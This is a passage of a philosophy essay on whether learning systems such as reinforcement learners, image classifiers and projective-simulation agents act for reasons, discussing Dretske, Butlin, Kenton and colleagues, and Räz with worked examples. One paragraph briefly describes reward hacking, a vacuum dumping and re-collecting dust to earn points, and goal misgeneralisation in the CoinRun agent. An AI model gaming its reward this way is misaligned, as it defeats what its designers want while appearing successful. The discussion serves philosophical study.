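Dretske's other example is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower. Paige and Whitham, in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia*, report that the plants shift from darker to lighter flowers as hummingbirds leave during the season. The remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, prefers lighter flowers, and plants that shift reproduce better than those that do not. Each plant must have an internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Botanists say that the plant changes colour "in order to"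 attract pollinators. Dretske objected, in a passage Bauer quotes, that the plants "would change color whether or not their behavior succeeded in attracting pollinators".

If this objection is about the plant's present behaviour, it also rules out the vacuum with frozen weights, which fails the results test just as the plant does but meets all three of Dretske's conditions. The vacuum differs from the plant in its past. The results of its own earlier behaviour formed the connection, whereas no gilia ever changed colour because an earlier change had brought it moths.

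### The argument and its premises

Dretske's argument can be put in six steps:

1. A system acts for a reason only if what an internal state represents helps to explain its behaviour.
2. To explain behaviour is to explain why an internal state causes the movement it does.
3. When a system learns from results, a state comes to cause a movement partly because of what it indicates.
4. A state that comes to cause a movement in this way acquires the function of indicating that feature, and so represents it.
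5. What the state represents therefore helps to explain the system's behaviour.
6. Neither evolution nor design can achieve this, so only systems that have learned can act for reasons.

The second step is open to doubt because people who ask for reasons rarely want to know about someone's distant past. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a person who opened a window because he wanted fresh air and thought that opening it would help. His desire and belief seem to explain why he opened the window then, not how he came to be a person who opens windows. Reasons also explain why people act differently on different occasions. Someone who left an umbrella at home yesterday takes it today because it is raining, but on Dretske's account the rain is only part of the trigger.

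A defender of Dretske could reply that the explanation has two parts. The rain puts the person into a certain state, and past learning explains why that state leads to taking an umbrella. People mention the rain and take the learning for granted. The reply is fair, but it means that what the state represents helps explain the action only through the part people usually leave unsaid.

Ludwig next objected that the third step depends on a link between one state and one movement. A person who believes that you have insulted him may insult you back, hit you, plot your downfall or, if he is timid, do nothing. What he does depends on his other beliefs and desires, so learning cannot simply have attached the belief to a movement. Dretske could reply that learning gives a state a role in combination with other states. Ludwig doubted that reinforcement could do this, because a reward depends on what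 reaches the senses, not on what the state indicates in the world beyond them.

Present-day neural networks weaken part of this objection. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games at a human level, receives the pixels on the screen and the game score. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so how one pattern in the network affects the choice of move can depend on many other patterns. Reinforcement can evidently produce states that aren't each tied to a fixed movement. But this doesn't show that the combined effects of these states depend on what they represent, which was the deeper part of Ludwig's doubt.

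### Does the content come too late?

A more serious difficulty arises between the fourth and fifth steps. The bird's visual state acquires the function of indicating pellets only once it causes pecking. Ludwig argues that the function then has nothing left to explain. The earlier correlation explains why the state causes pecking, and the representation is a product of the same process.

Putting Dretske's definition of representation into the explanation shows the problem. "The state causes pecking because it represents pellets" becomes "the state causes pecking because it came to cause some movement because it indicated pellets", which includes part of what it was supposed to explain. Dretske could avoid this by saying that a state represents whatever it indicated in the past, but then almost everything that lasts for any length of time, including tree rings, would represent something.

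At a conference in 1991, Dretske responded that the content of a state points to the real cause. On this view, saying that the bird pecked because it believed there were pellets directs attention to the past correlation. Ludwig finds this implausible, and asks why we should mention the belief at all if we could mention the correlation directly. The response also seems to give up Dretske's original claim that content makes a difference to behaviour, since content that only points to a cause doesn't itself cause the behaviour.

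Hofmann and Schulte (2014), whom Butlin cites among Dretske's critics, argue that the structuring cause is the fact that the state and the feature occurred together, and not even the information. Suppose that the field next to the bird's is full of red beads, so that the bird's visual state is a poor guide to pellets in the area as a whole. If the bird never went there while it was learning, the beads made no difference to the connection, which formed because of the pellets the bird actually saw and ate. Hofmann and Schulte also object that Dretske would have to distinguish between meanings far more finely than seems plausible.

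If these critics are right, Dretske has not shown that meaning causes behaviour, but he has still identified a way features of the world can shape a system through the results of its own actions. The vacuum turns at damp readings partly because the floors were wet when it slipped, and nothing similar is true of the thermostat.

Even if Dretske successfully explains how content causes behaviour, Ludwig notes that it is unclear whether he meets Davidson's other requirement, that reasons make sense of the action from the agent's point of view. *Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. In the first kind, the agent cares only about the outcome and need not be able to care whether the action is reasonable. The bird's pecking fits that description well, and those who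 accept the taking condition will say that it is not acting for a reason.

### Why learning, and not evolution or design?

The sixth step excludes everything that has not learned. Dennett (1991) objected that it is unclear why learning must set up the relationship between the environment, the internal state and the behaviour, when evolution or a designer could set up the same one. Butlin says the simplest answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but he finds this answer unsatisfying. It also has little force against Dennett, who is willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat.

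There may be other grounds for excluding thermostats. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, points out that a single mechanism explains all the thermostat's behaviour that one might want to explain by its goals. This point applies however the mechanism came about, so it would also exclude a learned mechanism that was equally simple, and it might count against the vacuum.

Dretske argued that natural selection explains why there are plants of a certain kind, not why any particular plant is as it is. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the idea with a room open only to children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why all the children in the room read at that level, but not why any one of them does. Similarly, the moths' preferences may explain why most gilias change colour, but an individual gilia changes colour because of the genes it inherited. Learning,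 by contrast, changes the individual. Dretske needed a difference of this kind between learning and evolution because, as Bauer notes, he accepted elsewhere that natural processes can give states the function of representing things.

This answer does not work for design. A designer may have built a particular thermostat the way it is because its state correlates with temperature. Dretske would have to say that this information guided the designer, not the thermostat. Butlin suggests that the learning requirement could be supported by appeal to autonomy, which a standard AI textbook understands as some independence from what an agent's designers knew. The vacuum is more autonomous than the thermostat because its engineers did not know which floors in the house would be slippery. But on this view learning matters as a source of independence, and something else might also provide that.

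### Swampman

If acting for reasons requires a history of learning, an exact copy of a person could fail to act for reasons. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. When it rains, this Swampman takes an umbrella and says that he wants to keep dry. Learning did not form the connection between his internal states and his movements, so on Dretske's account he does not take the umbrella for a reason.

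Many people find it hard to believe that acting for reasons requires the kind of learning Dretske describes. In Ludwig's version of the case, someone discovers that he has existed for exactly five minutes, and is still comfortable explaining his actions by his reasons. For those who think five minutes is too short to have any thoughts, Ludwig extends the time to thirty years, but stipulates that the person's dispositions did not come from that kind of learning.

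Dretske accepted the consequence. He compared Swampman to a car that comes together by chance and exactly matches his own, including a fuel gauge that does not move. The gauge in his own car is broken, but the one in the accidental car is not, because it was never supposed to indicate the fuel level. Likewise, Swampman's states do not yet have the function of indicating anything. Butlin also thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent. On this view, Swampman has no reasons at first but will acquire them as he learns from what happens to him.

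The comparison is better evidence that functions depend on history than that reasons do. If Swampman found that the umbrella was torn, he would look for a raincoat. He would pass the results test and the novelty test from his first minute, and would guide his movements as closely as any ordinary person does. Anyone who denies that he has reasons must hold that no experiment on his behaviour or his brain could reveal what he lacks.

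Artificial systems raise a more practical version of the problem, because engineers can copy the weights of one trained vacuum into a thousand others that have never slipped. A strict reading of Dretske's second condition excludes the copies, since it requires each system to do the learning itself. But the copies, unlike Swampman, are not accidents. They turn at damp readings because the first vacuum slipped on wet floors, and it would be strange if only the first vacuum acted for a reason. If the copies also act for reasons, they do so through a connection inherited from another system's experience. It is then harder to explain why a plant does not act for reasons when it inherits a connection that its ancestors' success preserved, which brings back Dennett's question.

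### Dretske on artificial intelligence

Dretske did not think his account allowed for intelligent machines. Butlin reports that in a 1993 paper, *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske argued that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, which are networks of simple connected units, like today's neural networks.

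Paul McNamara replied in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) that it is enough for an internal state already in the machine to become representational, even if the machine did not acquire that state through its own interaction with the environment. Engineers could therefore build in states that are "destined" to acquire particular representational properties and to affect behaviour because of them. For example, a vacuum might leave the factory with a weak connection between damp readings and turning, which its first slips then strengthen. The information in those readings would help to explain why the connection is now strong enough to turn the machine, though not why the connection first existed.

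Dretske's denial is even less convincing for systems such as DQN. Its engineers chose the network, the learning algorithm and the game score as the reward, but they did not decide which patterns on the screen should lead to which moves. DQN formed those connections by playing, and it formed them partly because the patterns correlated with situations in the game where certain moves led to higher scores. DQN is artificial in the sense that people made it, but its behaviour can still be a product of learning.

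Dretske counted what the bird learned as its own, even though evolution gave the bird its taste for the pellets. If that is acceptable, an artificial origin is not enough to disqualify DQN, even if one objects that its engineers gave it its reward and so whatever it learned ultimately served their purposes. The three conditions may admit too many machines, since Butlin argues that even an image classifier, which only labels pictures, meets them.

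## Learning from consequences

Butlin's example of a classifier is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It gives each category a probability, and supervised learning on labelled pictures gradually raises the probability of the correct label. Butlin points out that the trained network meets all three of Dretske's conditions. A certain pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, it has learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs, and it learned this partly because of the correlation.

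Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue any goal. It has the function of classifying pictures, but a heart has the function of pumping blood, and hearts are not agents. Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. A follower of Dretske could insist that AlexNet is a very simple agent whose goal is to give correct labels. To answer this objection, Butlin needs a difference between AlexNet and systems that do pursue goals, and he finds one in how reinforcement learners learn.

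### What AlexNet lacks

DQN, the system that plays Atari games, makes moves that change what appears on the screen next, whereas the label AlexNet gives a picture doesn't affect which picture it sees next. AlexNet also receives the correct label for every picture during training, while the only feedback DQN receives is the change in the score. A move may leave the score unchanged and still be the only way to reach a part of the game where high scores are possible. To play well, DQN must therefore learn the instrumental value of moves, that is, which ones are worth making because of what they make possible later.

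Butlin builds this into a definition of an agent with two parts:

1. The system responds differently to different inputs, and it does so as a result of a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. It uses information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and its function is to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game.

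A system could have some responses that it learned and others that are instrumentally useful without being an agent. Suppose someone attaches AlexNet to a robot that a programmer has given an efficient route through one particular maze. The combined machine has learned to label pictures, but its labels have no further effects. Its turns are useful because they get it through the maze, but it did not learn them. For agency, Butlin requires that a system learn its responses because of what they lead to.

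Even if AlexNet's answers affected which picture came next, it could not learn to give a wrong answer now to get easier pictures later. Its training algorithm compares each answer only with the correct label for that picture.

### How later rewards affect earlier choices

DQN learns by a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, the learner computes the temporal difference error:

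R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The learner then corrects the old estimate by a fraction of this error, as the vacuum did after each slip.

Suppose the robot vacuum is in the hall, state s₁. It can clean the doormat, which earns 1 point and ends the run, or cross a bare corridor to the kitchen, state s₂, which earns nothing. Cleaning up spilled flour in the kitchen earns 10 points and ends the run. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the learner corrects each estimate by half the error. The table shows the first three runs in which the vacuum crosses the corridor.

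| Run | Error for crossing the corridor | New estimate for crossing | Error for cleaning up the flour | New estimate for cleaning up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first run, the vacuum learns only that cleaning up flour earns points. On the second, it crosses the corridor to the kitchen, where its best estimate is already 5, so its estimate for crossing rises to 2.25. The estimate for the doormat can never exceed 1, so from now on the vacuum will cross the corridor whenever it goes by its estimates, even though crossing itself has never earned it a point. Over further runs, its estimate for crossing will approach 9, which is the 10 points for cleaning up the flour, discounted by one step.

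The result depends on γ. If γ were 0, the error for crossing would always be 0, and the vacuum would settle on the doormat. It would still be learning from rewards, but it would not be sensitive to instrumental value, so on Butlin's definition it would not be an agent. The result also depends on exploration. If the vacuum tried the doormat first and then always took the option with the higher estimate, it would never find the flour, so learners of this kind usually take some actions at random.

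Other methods do the same thing without passing estimates from state to state. In Monte Carlo control, the learner completes many episodes, adds up the reward that followed each action in each state, and averages the totals. It needn't represent which state an action leads to. But the totals after crossing the corridor are higher because crossing leads to the flour, and Butlin considers this enough.

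### Bandits and planners

A multi-armed bandit problem is like trying to win as much as possible from a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Programs that solve such problems learn from rewards, sometimes very efficiently. Butlin says they are not generally agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the machines, so there is no point in choosing a pull for the situation it leads to.

A good solver sometimes pulls a lever that seems worse than another because the result will help it choose better later. The pull changes the solver's records, though not the slot machines. If those records count as part of the solver's situation, the pull has instrumental value. Solvers that merely explore at random would still not count as acting for reasons, but it is hard to see why a solver that calculates how useful the information will be should also be excluded.

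A different problem comes from planners, which work out a good policy from a model of the environment that a programmer has supplied. If someone gives the vacuum a floor plan and a list of dirty rooms, it can compute the best route and cross the corridor on its first run. Butlin denies that a planner is an agent, because it has not learned and has little autonomy. But he counts R-Max as an agent. This algorithm fills in tables of what each action leads to and how much reward each state gives, then searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. The vacuum with the floor plan could choose by the same calculation, so the two would differ only in where their tables came from.

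A small change would also reverse the verdict on the planner, because Butlin's definition requires only that the process include learning. The vacuum with the floor plan would seem to become an agent if it had to find out for itself whether the kitchen door was open, though it would hardly be pursuing anything new. Excluding the planner is the least convincing of Butlin's exclusions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) offers a definition that avoids it, in which an agent's essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. This definition would include the planner but apparently exclude DQN, which has no such model.

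### Systems frozen after training

Butlin defines an agent as a system that performs actions. On this account, an output is an action if the system produces it because of a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value. A reinforcement learner therefore becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and remains one after engineers freeze its weights. Butlin prefers this to defining agency as the ability to learn in the right way, which would make a system an agent before its training started but not after its weights were frozen.

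Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, reach the opposite verdict. On their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. In their example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the wrong direction. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability:

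0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse tries to go left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3. Now suppose that the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse can find this out. It will start going left. A frozen policy would keep going right and get the cheese only 30 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore hold that the training process is an agent, but that the trained policy in general is not. Similarly, they count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, because the thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

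The disagreement bears on whether learning agents can act for reasons, because Kenton and colleagues think the central feature of agents is that reasons move them. The frozen vacuum with better wheels, which still avoids damp tiles that are now harmless, is a good case for their side. It takes detours because it slipped in the past, and the present consequences of driving over the tiles could not change that. Their view also gets some support from Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), who in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* criticise researchers for treating learning as a search that ends once the system has found a solution, and suggest treating it as continual adaptation instead.

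But a network with frozen weights could still adapt to some changes in the consequences of its actions, if its input includes recent results and it has learned to act differently when they are bad. Kenton and colleagues' phrase "in general" allows for such a system. Whether a frozen system counts as an agent on their definition then depends on which changes it can still adapt to, and an experimenter can test this.

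### Supervised copies and recorded data

Once a reinforcement learner has a policy, a developer can list the action it takes in each state and train another network on the list by supervised learning. If the training succeeds, the copy does whatever the original does. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. The copy's training algorithm only compared its outputs with the listed actions, and would have worked equally well on a list of foolish ones. Instrumental value explains why those actions are on the list, but it had no influence on how the copy learned them.

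The verdict is harder to defend when one compares this copy with a vacuum into which an engineer has loaded another vacuum's weights. Actions that led to reward shaped the loaded weights, so by Butlin's reasoning that vacuum might well count as an agent, even though it has never learned anything itself. But the supervised copy also owes its behaviour to actions that led to reward, though less directly. If only the vacuum with the loaded weights counts, it must be because supervised training replaced a process that responded to consequences with one that did not.

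Butlin does not discuss learning from recorded data, which falls between his cases. Suppose a developer has a log of another vacuum's runs, with each state, action, reward and next state. A new vacuum can apply the temporal difference formula to the log without moving. If the log contains one run through the corridor, processing that run's steps in order twice gives the same 2.25 as before. The new vacuum is like AlexNet in that it has never acted and so has not affected the data it learns from. But the calculation uses information about which action led to which state, and it promotes reward over whole runs, so it seems to meet Butlin's definition.

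His reasoning elsewhere in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, partly because their outputs do not affect their inputs during training, so they cannot learn to exploit such effects. The recorded-data case shows that this argument is too strong, because a system can learn from a log what its actions would lead to if the log contains the relevant consequences and the algorithm uses them.

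A system that learns from the consequences recorded in a log can behave differently from one that imitates the same log, even if neither has acted for itself. Suppose the recorded vacuum cleaned the doormat on nine runs out of ten and chose the corridor on the other. A network that imitates it will usually clean the doormat. A learner that applies the temporal difference formula to the corridor run will come to prefer the corridor after enough passes through the log, and will do better than the vacuum it learned from. However, if a network overestimates the value of an action that was never taken in the log, it has no recorded result to correct the mistake, whereas a vacuum in a real house could try the action and find out.

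### How a history could ground a goal

Butlin also draws on theories of biological function to explain how an agent's behaviour can succeed or fail by a standard that does not simply depend on an observer's preferences. According to the selected effects theory, the function of a trait is whatever natural selection favoured it for. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, mentions zebra stripes, which some biologists think evolved because they deter biting flies. If so, deterring flies is a function of the stripes, but entertaining tourists is not. The theory also accounts for malfunction. Garson takes a trait's function to depend on its history, and its ability to perform that function to depend on its present dispositions, so a broken arm still has its function even though it cannot perform it.

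Several philosophers have extended the theory to learning by trial and error. Suppose an animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and only pulling the lever brings food. The animal comes to pull the lever more often, and on this view pulling it has acquired the function of producing food. Earlier versions of the theory required something like copying, as when genes copy themselves. Garson thinks it is enough that a disposition outlasts competing dispositions because of its effects.

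Garson's theory is liberal, but it allows functions only in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. This excludes cases such as rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but withstanding the waves is not the function of their hardness, and Garson says the rocks are merely a collection. Nicholas Shea, on whom Butlin relies, gives no general rule and instead lists the processes that produce functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. His list does not cover a leak in a gas hose, even if the leak persists because the gas poisons everyone who tries to mend it. The vacuum's two options would meet Garson's requirement, since the vacuum passes up the doormat whenever it crosses the corridor. But Garson offers his theory as an account of biological functions, not those of artefacts, so extending it to machines needs a separate argument. Butlin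 argues, in part, that learning itself has a function in machines as in animals, whether from evolution or from a designer.

Butlin attributes functions to features of a system and goals to whole systems. AlexNet's panda pattern has a function, since training preserved it because it led to the right label. A reinforcement learner also has a goal, because it collects information about what followed its outputs and uses this to change its own dispositions, by rules that tend to produce more reward over an episode. We can therefore explain and judge its actions by what they contribute to reward. If a fault makes the trained vacuum stop at the doormat, it has done badly by the standard of its own learning history, even if its owner only cares about the doormat.

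It is less clear which goal a training history grounds. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways that training on rewards can produce agents with unwanted goals. In goal misspecification, the reward does not match what the designers want. A vacuum that earns points for dirt collected might tip out its dust and collect it again. This vacuum succeeds by the standard that Butlin describes. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that differs from the one rewarded in training, as with the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. That agent fails by the standard of its training, in which only the coin brought reward. But it is indifferent to the coin, so "trying to get the coin, and doing so badly" describes it poorly. The standard of success that a history supplies can therefore differ from what the agent is disposed to pursue.

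Butlin acknowledges that he is using "goal" in a special sense, which is not meant to cover what a person has in mind when acting or what distinguishes an animal's goal-directed behaviour from its habits. There are also limits on what reward can express. Abel and colleagues report a proof that a reward signal of the usual kind can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone who thinks that justice and happiness cannot be weighed against each other has preferences that no such reward could express. If all of an artificial agent's goals come from reward, it cannot have a goal that reflects such preferences.

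### Same behaviour, different verdicts

A frozen reinforcement learner and its supervised copy may behave identically in every situation from now on, yet Butlin regards only the original as an agent. This is the Swampman problem again, in a form that engineers could produce. Cao notes that historical accounts of representation, which depend on how a system came to be as well as on how it works now, also fit badly with scientific practice. Psychologists and neuroscientists attribute representations to systems without first establishing how the systems acquired them.

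Butlin mainly replies that accounts based on what happens inside a system at the moment of acting have trouble telling AlexNet and DQN apart. Neither does much reasoning before it responds, so one has to look at how they learned to see why they respond as they do. This is fair but incomplete, because the two also differ in what they compute when they respond. DQN outputs estimates of future reward, while AlexNet outputs probabilities of labels. Someone who wanted to avoid appealing to history could say that DQN is an agent because it uses those estimates to choose what to do.

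That alternative does not work in every case. Some reinforcement learners, such as the CoinRun agent, keep only a policy when training ends, and the CoinRun agent's critic plays no part in choosing its moves. A network trained by supervised learning to copy such a policy could have the same structure and, in principle, even the same weights. If the original is an agent and the copy is not, the only difference between them is how they were trained.

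While both systems are still learning, they would respond differently if someone always cleaned up the flour before the vacuum arrived, so that crossing the corridor no longer earned a reward. The reinforcement learner's estimate for crossing would fall below its estimate for the doormat. The supervised copy would go on crossing for as long as its training examples showed crossing. This difference fits the idea that only the reinforcement learner is sensitive to consequences. Butlin's verdict is hardest to accept once the engineers freeze both systems, because the difference then disappears. Having a function may depend on a system's history, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money because of where it came from. But when people ask whether an agent is acting for a reason, they usually want to know what is guiding it now.

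### A goal without a reason

Even if Butlin is right about goals, a system with a goal might not act for reasons. The flour is a reason why the trained vacuum crosses the corridor, since the vacuum would not have learned to cross if there had been no flour to clean up. But for the flour to be the reason for which the vacuum crosses, the vacuum would have to cross in light of the fact that there is flour in the kitchen.

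It is hard to find anything in the vacuum that could play this role. In the hall, its estimate is about 9 for crossing and about 1 for the doormat. The estimate for crossing would be the same if crossing earned 9 points at once and ended the run, or if the kitchen contained spilled sugar instead of flour. The number sums up the consequences of crossing without indicating what they are. The vacuum can therefore prefer crossing without representing anything in favour of it except the number itself.

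A defender of Butlin might say that the number is enough, and that the vacuum's reason is that crossing brings more reward, since people do sometimes act on a bare recommendation. Someone might order a dish only because a guidebook gives it nine out of ten. But the diner understands that the score measures how good the food is, and might ignore it on learning that the chef had left, whereas the vacuum's number simply determines its choice.

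The vacuum's case has an order of means and ends similar to that of Anscombe's man at the pump. Crossing the corridor is a means of reaching the kitchen, which is a means of earning points. Temporal difference learning uses this order to compute the estimate, but the estimate doesn't include it. The man knows what the pumping is for while he pumps, whereas nothing in the vacuum connects the corridor with the flour when it sets off. Butlin seems to have seen a gap here. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) treats reinforcement learners in general as minimal agents, but reserves action for reasons for those that search ahead with a model of their environment.

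## Whose reasons the learned dispositions are

Even if the vacuum does not cross the corridor for a reason, it learned its preference for crossing from its own runs through the house. It is natural to say that this preference is the vacuum's own, but that it would be the programmer's if a programmer had written it in at the factory. This ownership matters because an agent hardly acts for its own reasons if it only carries out what someone else has decided.

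Autonomy, the independence from a designer's knowledge that Butlin appealed to, captures part of this. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it has perceived and learned. The least autonomous programs have what *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) calls "imported" intelligence, and they cope only with situations that their designers anticipated and wrote rules for.

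Autonomy in this sense depends on what the behaviour relies on, not on what the designer could foresee. The vacuum's engineers may have known that there would be flour in the kitchen, but if they did not build that knowledge into the machine, it still had to find the flour itself.

### Control that an agent has to acquire

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, makes a similar idea a condition of being an agent. He holds that an agent must control what it does, and that it has control only if the mechanism that produces its behaviour belongs to it. In his view, an agent comes to own such a mechanism by learning, so nothing can be an agent without having learned. He applies this to people too, holding that a newborn baby is not yet an agent and becomes one by acting on the world and noticing how it responds.

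The thesis resembles Dretske's learning requirement, but it rests on control rather than information. Räz also has a thin kind of agency in mind. He requires only that an agent own the mechanism behind its behaviour, not that it have intentions or own reasons.

The claim that learning is the only way to acquire ownership is the step that most needs support. Räz supports it by comparing very simple systems, in which one can see exactly what the designer contributed and what came later. He takes them from projective simulation, a model devised by the physicists Hans Briegel and Gemma De las Cuevas.

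### Projective simulation and the invasion game

The memory of a projective simulation agent is a network of clips. A clip is a short fragment of experience, such as the sight of an arrow or a step to the left. One-way links connect the clips, and each link has a weight. When the agent perceives something, the matching clip becomes active, and the activity then hops from clip to clip at random until it reaches a clip for an action, which the agent performs. The chance of each hop depends on the weights:

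probability of a hop = weight of that link / total weight of all links leaving the clip

If the action earns a reward, the links that led to it grow stronger. The agent can also forget, which means that every weight drifts back towards its starting value of 1. With f as the rate of forgetting, the rule for a link that the agent has just used is:

new weight = old weight − f × (old weight − 1) + reward

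For all other links, the reward term is zero.

Briegel and De las Cuevas illustrate this with the invasion game. An attacker and a defender face each other at one of a row of doors. The attacker shows an arrow, then moves one door to the left or right. The defender, the learning agent, sees the arrow and also moves one door to the left or right. It earns a reward of 1 if it blocks the attacker. At first the arrows mean nothing to it. Each arrow is linked to both moves with a weight of 1, so each move has probability 1/2.

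Suppose the defender sees the right arrow, happens to go right and earns a reward. The weight of that link rises to 2, and the probability of going right at the next right arrow is 2/3. After eight such rewards, without forgetting, the weights are 9 and 1 and the probability is 9/10. A wrong move earns nothing and, without forgetting, changes nothing. On average, the defender must see the arrow about 11 times to earn the eight rewards.

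Any single defender's record is erratic, so experimenters average over many. In *Projective simulation for classical learning agents*, Mautner, Makmal and colleagues (2013) averaged most of their results over at least 10,000 defenders. They also describe the agent as model-free, because nothing in it predicts the next state or the next reward. The name "projective simulation" therefore suggests more than the basic version does, since its walk through memory is a single hop from an arrow to a move.

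In larger versions, the walk can pass through other clips on the way. Briegel and De las Cuevas trained defenders on red arrows and then switched to blue ones. Some of the defenders had links between arrows of the same shape, so the walk could go from the clip of a blue right arrow to the clip of a red one, which had a strong link to the correct move. These defenders learned the blue arrows faster. But if the links between colours became too strong, the walk went back and forth between red and blue for so long that a defender with limited time reached the door too late.

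### When the arrows change their meaning

After 250 rounds of the basic game, the attacker begins to point the wrong way. Räz uses this reversal to compare the learner with three versions that he does not regard as agents. One has fixed links from each arrow to the move that was correct at the start. Another always moves at random. The third has fixed links and an added rule to repeat a move that earned a reward and switch after one that did not.

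| Version | Success before the reversal | Just after it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Rises to over 90% | Under 10% | Returns to its old level |
| Fixed links | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed links with the switching rule | Near 100% | Misses once for each arrow | 100% |

The learner's figures come from one of several curves, which differ in how much the agents forget. Forgetting helps after the reversal. A defender with weights of 9 and 1 that forgets nothing now makes the correct move only one time in ten. It needs eight more rewards just to make the two moves equally likely, and collecting them takes about 32 sightings of the arrow because most of its moves earn nothing. If the defender forgets, its old habit fades even before it happens to make the correct move.

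Forgetting also limits how often the agent can succeed, because it keeps losing part of what is still true. Briegel and De las Cuevas derive an approximate formula for the highest success rate. It gives about 98 per cent if each weight loses 1 per cent of its excess over 1 in every round, and about 91 per cent if each loses 5 per cent. The best rate of forgetting depends on how often the world changes, and in this model the designers choose the rate.

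Räz says that the versions with fixed links and with random moves are not agents because they did not acquire their mechanisms and never could. The switching rule is a harder case for him because a defender that follows it depends on its past, passes the results test, and handles the reversal better than the learner does. Räz still denies that this defender is an agent, because its designers specified its reaction to every possible history. He argues that in a real learner, the function from past and present inputs to outputs must itself be able to change.

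But the learner has a fixed function of this kind too. Anyone who knows the learning rule and has a record of the arrows, moves and rewards can calculate the weights. For example, eight rewards and no forgetting lead to 9/10 in every such defender. The learner updates a set of weights and the switching version updates a note of which move to make next, each by a rule that the designers wrote.

The two rules do differ in how much they assume about the environment. The switching rule assumes that each arrow has one right answer. If the arrows were accurate only 80 per cent of the time, a defender with this rule would abandon a good move after every misleading arrow, and would block 68 per cent of attacks. The learner without forgetting would slowly approach 80 per cent, the best anyone could do by watching the arrows. This learner relies less on its designers' knowledge and more on its own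 experience, so it is more autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense. But this difference in autonomy is one of degree, and does not support a sharp line between agents and everything else.

A maze experiment shows more clearly what designers can leave out. Projective simulation agents could be in any of 46 positions and earned a reward only on reaching the goal. At first they wandered for several hundred steps, but with practice they needed about 15, and the shortest route takes 14. Räz points out that nobody gave them the route. The designers did give them a way to learn it, a rule by which later moves get a larger share of the reward, and chose how quickly the share shrinks for earlier moves. When it did not shrink at all, the agents still needed more than 800 steps after 100 attempts.

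Räz accepts that the basic model does not determine its own learning rule or network layout, and he suggests letting it determine more of both. One version forms new clips for what several arrows have in common, such as "right arrow of any colour". In a test where every arrow came in a new colour, a model with such clips learned, while a model without them could only guess because no arrow appeared twice. But the designers had supplied both the categories of colour and direction and the rule for making the clips. Any system that learns how to learn must still start with some rule it did not learn.

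### Are the weights the defender's reasons?

Räz suggests that the learned probabilities are simple "reasons" (his quotation marks) and that they are the model's own. He also says that the model contains no representation of reasons. These remarks are consistent only if the probabilities are reasons why the defender goes right, but not reasons for which it goes right.

A person who had learned the game would go right because the attacker was about to go right. She would not cite the strength of her tendency to go right when she sees that arrow, just as a smoker would not cite his craving as a reason to smoke. The basic defender has a clip for the arrow and a clip for the move, but none for where the attacker will be, so even if it owns its disposition, it does not follow that it has a reason for its move.

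A variant of the model comes closer. Each link carries a tag that records whether the move earned a reward the last time. If the tag is bad, the agent does not make the move but returns to the arrow and lets the activity hop again, up to a set number of tries. Briegel and De las Cuevas call this reflection. Suppose the correct move has a good tag, the other has a bad one, and the agent gets two tries. If p is the probability of hopping to the correct move, the probability of making it is then:

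1 − (1 − p)²

This turns 0.5 into 0.75, and 0.9 into 0.99. The tag is separate from the disposition and can hold it back. The tag records that the move worked last time, and that kind of fact can count in favour of a move. But the agent cannot weigh this fact against anything else, such as signs that the attacker has changed its habits.

### Chance moves

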